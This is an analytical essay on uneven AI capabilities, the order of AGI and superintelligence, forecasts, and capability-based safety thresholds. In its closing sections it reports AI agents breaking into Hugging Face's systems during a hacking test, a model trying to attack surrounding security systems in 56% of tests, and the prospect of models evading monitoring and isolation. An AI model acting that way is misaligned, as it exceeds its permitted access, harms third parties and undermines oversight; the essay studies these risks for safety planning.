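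Telling a deep world from a contingent one requires a different test. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual skill that models haven't trained on and checking whether it improves along with their general ability. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what the training data contained. Developers do know, and they could also test a model before and after extra training in mathematics to see whether its planning or social judgement had changed. If training on easily checked tasks also improved abilities that are hard to check, a major reason to expect unevenness to last would be much weaker.

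The most useful experiment might be to give AI agents and ordinary new employees the same unfamiliar job for six months, with the same instruction and colleagues. Their performance in the first week would mostly reflect what they already knew. How much they improved after that would show whether the agents could learn what their original training had left out.

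## Does AGI still come before superintelligence?

Whether superintelligence can arrive before AGI depends partly on whether people define both by the same rule. It might seem possible if AI's strongest abilities keep improving while its weakest lag behind.

### What the definitions settle

In the invented example with five abilities, AGI arrives in year 6, when the last ability reaches the human median. If superintelligence means reaching +3 in every ability, which is better than about 99.9% of people, it would arrive in year 12, when the last ability, learning on the job, reaches that level. A threshold of +3 is low for superintelligence, but high enough to compare the rules.

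Both milestones could instead use the average of the five levels, which is −0.4 now and rises by 1.1 a year. AGI would then arrive after about 0.4 years and superintelligence after about 3.1. Both dates are much earlier, but AGI still comes first. The order can change only if each milestone has its own rule:

| | Superintelligence: every ability at +3 (year 12) | Superintelligence: average at +3 (year 3.1) |
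|---|---|---|
| **AGI: every ability at the median (year 6)** | AGI first, by 6 years | Superintelligence first, by 2.9 years |
| **AGI: average at the median (year 0.4)** | AGI first, by 11.6 years | AGI first, by 2.7 years |

An average can never be lower than the lowest level in it, so it reaches any threshold at least as early as the weakest ability does. This makes the reversal possible. But the "superintelligence" of year 3.1 would be odd, because it would be above +7 in knowledge and mathematics while still below the median person at long projects and at learning on the job.

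The reversal also depends on how the average is calculated and where the threshold is set. If any level above +3 counts as +3, great strength in mathematics can't make up for weakness elsewhere, and the average doesn't reach +3 until year 12. Raising the threshold also removes the reversal. If it were +6.3, roughly the level of the best person in the world, the average would reach it about a month after AGI.

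People do mix rules in practice. In September 2025, Fortune reported Sam Altman as saying that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it could make scientific discoveries people can't make on their own. He also said such AI might still be unable to do some things people find easy. His standard depends only on the peak of a capability profile, so AI could meet it long before AGI. Someone could argue that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof already meets it.

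Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by putting both milestones on one scale. They take inspiration from the Legg–Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight, but they use it only informally. They also require an ASI to be superhuman at virtually all tasks people care about, so any ASI is also an AGI.

This makes the usual order safe to assume but not very informative. Some abilities may be superhuman long before the last one reaches the human median, so many of the effects people expect from superintelligence could come before AGI. The order also doesn't tell us how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence will be.

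### Could the gap almost vanish?

The gap in the example is six years because learning on the job improves by only half a standard deviation a year. The gap would still be six years if the other abilities were at +10 or +100.

Some writers on AI safety nevertheless expect a very short gap between AGI and superintelligence. They argue that today's models may lack only one or two abilities needed for general intelligence, such as continuing to learn from experience. If so, the first system to gain what is missing would also have the vast knowledge and speed of today's models, and could run as many copies. This is called an overhang because those strengths exist before the missing abilities do.

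Suppose that learning on the job stayed at −3 until somebody made a discovery in year 7. The other four abilities would all be at +3 or higher by then. If the discovery raised learning straight to +3, AGI and superintelligence would arrive on the same day. If it raised learning only to the median and progress then continued at the old rate, superintelligence would not arrive until year 13.

So an overhang isn't enough by itself. The missing ability must also either arrive at a superhuman level or improve very quickly afterwards. Fast improvement is plausible because thousands of copies of the AI could learn from thousands of jobs and share what they learned. But the first version of a new method is often poor, and companies usually try new methods on small models first. Several weak versions might appear before one matched the median person.

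Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, predicts that AI will be only modestly ahead of people for years, perhaps decades. It notes that computers are vastly better than people at multiplication, less far ahead at chess, and were then still behind at writing novels and software, so their advantage may shrink as problems become more open-ended. The software example is now out of date, but the essay's other argument still applies. AI research depends on expensive training runs, so a million Einsteins would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

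The same essay describes how a small advantage can grow. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long to finish. On a large project with many layers of planning, a slightly better researcher could therefore be much more productive. That would shorten the gap if planning, rather than computing power, were limiting AI research.

### From matching a person to beating an organisation

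The length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence also depends on whom a superintelligence has to beat. *Four Phases of AGI* divides AGI into blurry bands, from below human level to superintelligence. The top band begins when AI could defeat humanity in a struggle for power. Because companies and governments can employ tens of millions of people, the essay argues that matching one person and surpassing society may be many orders of magnitude apart. It cites Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that computers would match one human brain in 2023 and all human brains in 2050.

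Counting brains probably exaggerates the difficulty. Once one AGI exists, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. If effective computing power keeps growing about tenfold a year, a company that could run only one copy at first could run 10,000 four years later. A real company would probably start with far more than one.

However, copies of a median person wouldn't make a research institute. Ten thousand people with no training in physics are unlikely to discover general relativity, however well they cooperate. Copies of the first AGI should do much better, because it would already be superhuman at many tasks, but its weakest abilities would still need to be good enough for the copies to work together. This is a strong reason to expect some gap between AGI and ASI under Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires an ASI to reliably beat tens of thousands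 of well-coordinated experts.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus forecasters have estimated the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021). Their median estimate fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 29.9 months by July 2025, and has changed little since.

The latest Metaculus forecast, from late October 2026, has a median gap of 28.1 months between AGI and superintelligence, based on 357 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast runs from about eight months to nearly ten years, so it is very uncertain. In July 2025, the forecast gave a 1.2% chance of a gap under a day and a 12.1% chance of one over 50 years.

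"Weak AGI" is a lower bar than the "first general AI system" in another Metaculus question. The median forecasts in October were September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for the general system. Adding 28 months to the weak AGI date gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the general system.

Few of the forecasters would probably agree with this. Different groups answered the three questions, and adding medians doesn't generally give the median of a sum. Still, this example shows how easily someone could combine published forecasts and conclude that superintelligence will come before AGI, when the forecasters just defined the terms differently.

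### Could superhuman services come first?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, questioned whether advanced AI would take the form of a single general agent. He expected companies to build many AI services, each for a limited purpose such as translating, designing or programming, and AI to automate more and more of the work of developing new ones. Together, the services could eventually do almost any task, including creating new services for unfamiliar tasks, without any one system pursuing its own goals across all of them.

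This would put superhuman services before an AGI agent, which might never be built. Cheaper computing makes part of the argument more plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Today's most expensive achievements, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, would become ordinary purchases even if the best models stopped improving.

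Forecasters also seem to expect a less independent system first. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected a superintelligent "oracle", which answers questions instead of acting in the world, after 22.4 months. The median answer to the question by casens was 32.6 months at the time.

But language models depart from Drexler's picture in one important way, because they combine many services in one network. Economics may continue to favour this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in 2026 that a company with limited computing power struggles to support two different kinds of model. R&D World reports that OpenAI pulled back from Sora, its video generator, because it relied on separate technology and was very expensive. In the same article, the psychologist Gary Marcus instead prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3 and doubts that AGI is the right goal for now.

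Customers may also want the agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. A business owner who buys separate services for accounting, marketing and stock control still has to decide what each should do. An agent that could run the whole business would save the owner that work. This becomes more valuable as the services get faster, because the owner's decisions then take up a larger share of the total time, as Amdahl's law describes.

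The dispute is partly about what counts as one system. Drexler's services would together meet the definition of AGI used here if they could do nearly every cognitive task at least as well as a typical person, including deciding which service to use, but not if people still had to coordinate them. Superhuman services are therefore very likely to come before AGI, but superintelligence would not.

### Could one ability decide everything first?

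A single ability might matter more than either AGI or superintelligence. In a 2020 essay on persuasion tools, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI that shapes people's beliefs could do enormous harm before AGI exists. A group with much better tools than its rivals might gain lasting power, or society might become unable to reason together about AI in time to deal with it.

The evidence on persuasion is too weak to support this argument, because most of AI's effect on opinions fades within months and it is hard to get people to listen. Persuasion no longer looks like the best example, although this doesn't refute the argument.

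Hacking may be a better example. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. The flaws could let an ordinary user take control of a computer, and the system confirmed them and drafted repairs without human help. An attacker doesn't need an AI that can run a shop or remember last week's meeting, because a person can choose the target and decide what to do with the access.

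The same ability also helps the people who repair the flaws. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, describes it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. A superhuman ability need not be decisive if everyone has it. One ability could determine the future by itself only if one group had a large lead in it and its rivals couldn't catch up or defend themselves in time.

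### Will there be an AGI moment?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made a more radical objection when he launched that report in India in February 2026. He said the idea of an AGI moment could be abandoned if AI remains jagged. Aiming for human level might have been exciting a few years ago, he said, but it is now "meaningless", because AI will be extremely weak in some ways and dangerous in others. On this view, the question of whether AGI or superintelligence comes first would have no clear answer.

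The five-ability example supports him to some extent. The date of AGI ranges from a few months away to year 6, depending on the rule, and nothing dramatic has to happen on any of those dates. Public announcements vary even more. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said AGI already exists. His example was an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He added that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia.

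Brockman agrees that AI will stay jagged but still expects AGI within a couple of years. He thinks AI's weakest abilities will improve until it can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The two views are compatible in principle, because AI could be far better at some tasks than others and still have no serious weakness. They differ over whether the weaknesses that matter will last.

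Bengio's conclusion also goes too far if a job needs a person until the AI overcomes its last weakness. By Amdahl's law, human work limits a project's speed even when it makes up only 1% of the project. A company might notice much more when that last 1% is automated than it did after any earlier improvement, even though the change came from a small advance in the AI's weakest ability.

But the last weakness will disappear at different times in different jobs, so there may be many such moments. Genewein and colleagues similarly think human-level AGI is more likely to cause a series of changes than a single transformative one. AGI would still have an arrival date under any exact definition, but people might not agree on it until years later, if ever.

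### Forecasts that put AI research first

The ability with the best claim to matter before AGI is AI research, because it could improve all the others. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed attempt to forecast this path. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two colleagues built it around five milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
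| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all of the company's AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Is ahead of the best people by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

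The first two milestones do not require general ability, so AI could take over research while its other skills lagged behind. But the second is called "superhuman" loosely, since its judgement only has to match the best person's. The Automated Coder requires even less. The project now defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

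AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for that point of mid-2028 from Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Lifland. Since December, each had moved his forecast about a year and a half earlier, mainly because agents had improved at coding faster than expected. Their median dates for TED-AI moved by a similar amount. A commenter on the update expected automated coding somewhat sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI somewhat later, which would leave more time for a lopsided AI to exist.

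In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it had moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, without governments or anyone else slowing them down.

The model doesn't show that automated coding will come before AGI as defined here. TED-AI has to match top experts, while AGI has to match only a typical person, so AGI could arrive well before TED-AI and perhaps before the Automated Coder. The project also says it calculates general abilities very roughly from abilities at AI research, so the model offers little independent evidence about how quickly skills such as running a business will follow.

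### Would automated coding quickly supply the rest?

In December 2025, Lifland forecast a 30% chance of reaching ASI within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three years, leaving a 40% chance that it takes longer. The forecast depends on how much AI speeds up coding and how much that speeds up everything else.

The project calls the first of these "coding uplift", the number of times faster that AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimate in August was 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. He put the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at about 20. The time this takes is

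5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date by only a year. Doubling every ten months instead of every five would move it to early 2030.

The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's surveys of its own employees gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the first survey covered only heavy users. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Output at the software company that He and colleagues studied was about 1.5 to 2 times as high as before, which fits Kokotajlo's estimate reasonably well.

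Faster coding helps research less as experiments become the bottleneck. A company that writes ten times as many experiments needs ten times as much computing power to run them all. To get more from the experiments it can run, it needs what the project calls research taste, which is the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Lifland estimates that the best researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher.

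Taste could start a feedback loop, with better AI choosing better experiments that lead to better AI. The loop speeds up only if each doubling of the rate of research takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

(1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b) years

Ten doublings would take just over three years if *b* is 0.7, as in the project's older model, and 26 years if it is 1.2, the median in the newer one. The newer model's estimate counts only improvements in taste, so extra computing power could make progress faster. In 38% of its simulations, taste alone is enough to make successive doublings quicker.

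The August update to the model makes a very fast transition less likely because it accounts for a company's need to train a new AI model before it can use most improvements. Halstead also thinks that real research has steps the model leaves out. But he and Lifland both expect AI to help design and manufacture computer hardware, which the model also omits and which would make a very long transition less likely.

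Evidence about taste is mixed. In early results from P-Zero Research, which the project cites, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement, but those tasks had checkable answers. Newer models did badly when METR had them design tests for AI systems, a task without an answer key. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed suggests that AI is already accelerating research, but it also relies on well-specified tests.

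Kokotajlo accepts that current models may be far worse than people at learning on the job. He doubts this will stop them from automating AI research, because companies could train models on a huge range of long tasks, keep very large files of notes and update the models regularly. Automated researchers could then look for a better way to learn. If he is right, AI could surpass the best AI researchers while still learning an ordinary office job more slowly than a new employee.

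That would be a clear case of a superhuman ability with very large consequences arriving before AGI. The remaining abilities might not follow quickly, because automated researchers with thousands of ideas for continual learning would still have to wait for slow tests, such as trying an AI in a job for six months.

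## What does this change for forecasts and safety planning?

If a government began inspecting advanced AI systems only once somebody had built AGI, AI could take over most AI research and transform the technology before the first inspection. The rule could also trigger inspections because of an AI that matched a typical researcher in every way, including speed and cost, even though such an AI would help a laboratory no more than one new employee would.

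An AI's lack of an ability is reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability. Claude's failure to stick to a discount policy in Anthropic's shop is very weak evidence about whether it can find flaws in software. Planners can also misjudge which abilities a danger requires, because AI may achieve the same result in a different way. Deep Blue made up for its weaker judgement of chess positions by searching more of them. An AI with poor research taste might try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work, if experiments are cheap enough.

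Other important changes can also come before AGI. AI that could do only 80% of jobs would still cause enormous upheaval. Whether an AI deserves moral concern may have little to do with human-level ability, since most people already care about the suffering of animals, which lack it.

"AGI" is still a useful shorthand, and it is much easier to explain to a minister than a list of thresholds. But the term becomes less useful as AI gets closer to any particular danger.

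### Which changes come first?

Early changes also affect who has power and what tools people have when later changes arrive. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) illustrates this with three hypothetical paths. An "intelligence explosion" here means AI improving AI at a rapidly increasing rate.

| Path | What happens before superintelligence | What is worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
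| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off the explosion | Prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up many industries and most research, while people learn by trial and error to manage AI agents | Develop legal and technical rules for agents, and keep power from concentrating |
| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Find ways to measure which AI tools deserve trust, and lay the groundwork for ambitious cooperation |

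On the silent path, AGI arrives in a world much like today's, so plans can rely on today's institutions. On the economic path, different people may be in charge by then, and mass layoffs may dominate politics. On the third path, leaders may understand their situation far better than anyone does now, or their own AI assistants may mislead them.

The strongest case for concentrating on AGI alone is that AI may follow the silent path, with progress too fast for other uses of AI to spread first. Work focused on that path may also do unusually large amounts of good, because the stakes would be very high, few other people would be paying attention, and the world would be fairly predictable until the breakthrough.

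Forethought replies that existing systems seem close to causing important changes, and that technology rarely advances in one huge jump. It also thinks people today have extra influence over early changes, since others can work on the later ones, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. It thinks the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to imagine, though it doesn't consider a focus on that path clearly wrong.

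Events since then support the reply, because AI proved famous theorems and became very good at hacking before anyone had clearly built AGI. But someone who gives the silent path only a 20% chance should still work mainly on it if their work would do more than four times as much good there as on the other paths. The disagreement is therefore at least as much about where people can help as about what will happen. Forethought adds that the order in which AI capabilities arrive isn't fixed, so speeding up tools that help people coordinate or that automate safety work may be worthwhile.

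### Thresholds for separate abilities

AI companies already base some safety decisions on particular abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. The framework doesn't track persuasion, so a model wouldn't reach either threshold by beating debate champions.

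OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds show how a company can measure progress without defining AGI. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. One test for Critical is whether AI produces a major model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is a doubling of speed, which is well short of that pace, though METR uses a different measure.

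OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Broadly, this means that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The evidence came from automated tests and from experts who assessed the model on well-protected software. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

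None of this required anyone to decide whether Astra was AGI. In November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A single AGI threshold would also have hidden the order of events. OpenAI's models were approaching the High level for biology in June 2025. The company first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and Astra reached Critical about seven months later.

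Separate thresholds have drawbacks too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI's limits also block some legitimate work by people trying to protect their systems. The Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and does its own assessment, so outsiders can't tell how it compares with other companies' thresholds. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra had come close to the threshold. There may be good reasons to revise it, but a rule offers less protection if the company it restrains can change it when a model nears the threshold.

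Broad limits on AI ability still appeal to AI companies. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anyone enforcing such a limit would have to specify which abilities it covered.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to put some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products at risk if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). Leaked documents reportedly defined AGI in the contract as AI that would bring in $100 billion for OpenAI, according to Keep the Future Human. That definition is easier to check than most, but a very profitable chatbot could meet it even if it couldn't run a shop.

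The companies first weakened the link and then removed it. In October 2025 they agreed that Microsoft would keep its rights until 2032. The amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April keeps that date but makes the licence non-exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the clause is gone, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the wording the same way. OpenAI no longer has to announce whether it has reached AGI, and no independent panel will decide whether it has.

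Just over four months later, OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived with Astra or might be close. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that experts disagreed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with earlier language models. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, said Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster. Under the old clause, this disagreement could have become a legal dispute over very large sums.

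Fixed dates avoid that problem, but they don't depend on the state of the technology. That is reasonable for a licence fee. A safety rule has to depend on what AI can do, so thresholds for particular abilities suit it better than a date or a declaration of AGI.

### Are uneven systems more dangerous?

Morris and colleagues think uneven abilities could raise some risks and lower others. An AI that is superhuman in one field but lacks common sense might cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. But if it lacks broad ability, it may need people's help to carry out complicated plans, which would make it less likely to escape human control than a more broadly capable AI. They say researchers still need to test these ideas, and they stress that they are not stating Google DeepMind's policy.

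An accident of this kind has already happened. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later used very hard tasks from the same test to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking.

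Higher peak ability therefore needn't mean more accidents, if training also teaches the model to respect limits. But OpenAI designed these tests itself, around a kind of failure it already knew about. As with KataGo, fixing a known weakness may leave others, so Astra's perfect result is weak evidence about how it would behave in other situations. It is also unclear whether the agents failed for lack of common sense, since an agent might understand that it is breaking into someone else's computer and do it anyway.

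In deliberate misuse, such as criminal hacking, the peak is dangerous by itself, because a person can supply whatever the AI lacks.

There is good support for the idea that uneven AI is less able to carry out long plans alone. An AI trying to gain and keep power over many months would have to remember what it had done, adapt to setbacks and deal with people trying to stop it. Agents still seem to be worse at this than people. But a damaging attack may take only hours. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without a person directing the attack, and the definition of Critical already covers attacks that need very little human guidance. A scaffold could also supply some of the missing memory and planning.

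Weak long-horizon agency therefore gives some protection against a long campaign but very little against a short attack. OpenAI's framework lists long-range autonomy as a research area, not as a tracked ability with its own thresholds. But it warns that a model with both this autonomy and strong hacking skills might get around the company's monitoring and isolation, so watching each ability only on its own would be a mistake. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both the floor and the peaks. A rising floor may mean that a model can carry out more complex plans, while the fastest-growing peaks show which parts of society need protection soonest.

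### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

Forecasts also need to be precise. "AGI by 2030" could mean before 2030 begins or before it ends, and it doesn't specify a definition of AGI. These five questions, all with a deadline of 31 December 2030, would be more useful. The numbers in them are only suggestions.

| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| AI research | Has any company made AI progress at least five times as fast as in 2024 for six months, according to outside assessors? |
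| Long projects with help | On 100 projects that would each take a professional a month, do clients accept at least 80 of an agent's results, with at most two hours of human help per project? |
| Long projects alone | Does an agent reach the same standard with no human help? |
| Reliability | Does an agent complete 300 varied one-day tasks in a row without a serious mistake? |
| Learning on the job | After six months in an unfamiliar office job, with the same training and colleagues, do most agents perform at least as well as the median new employee? |

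The reliability question needs a long run of tasks because a short one gives little evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds at 99% of tasks would complete ten in a row about 90% of the time, but 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. The two questions about long projects differ only in how much human help they allow, but that difference may matter a great deal for jobs. Morris and colleagues suggest that uneven AI is more likely to work alongside people, while AI without serious gaps might replace them quickly once it becomes cheaper.

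Somebody also has to run the tests. The job experiment would have to start by mid-2030, and if nobody paid for it, the organisers should cancel the question rather than record a "no".

The answers wouldn't be enough to define AGI. The long projects require professional skill, which AGI as defined here does not, and many other cognitive tasks are missing. But an AI that failed the job test would probably not be AGI.

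Separate forecasts can also show how likely AI is to transform research before it becomes generally human-level. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 60% chance of "yes" on AI research (*R*) and 40% on learning on the job (*J*). Then

P(R but not J) ≥ P(R) − P(J) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Even if fast AI research happened in every future where agents learned the job well, there would still be a 20% chance of fast research without that ability. The chance could be as high as 60%, depending on how closely the two are connected. A safety planner could not estimate this risk knowing only that a forecaster gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030.
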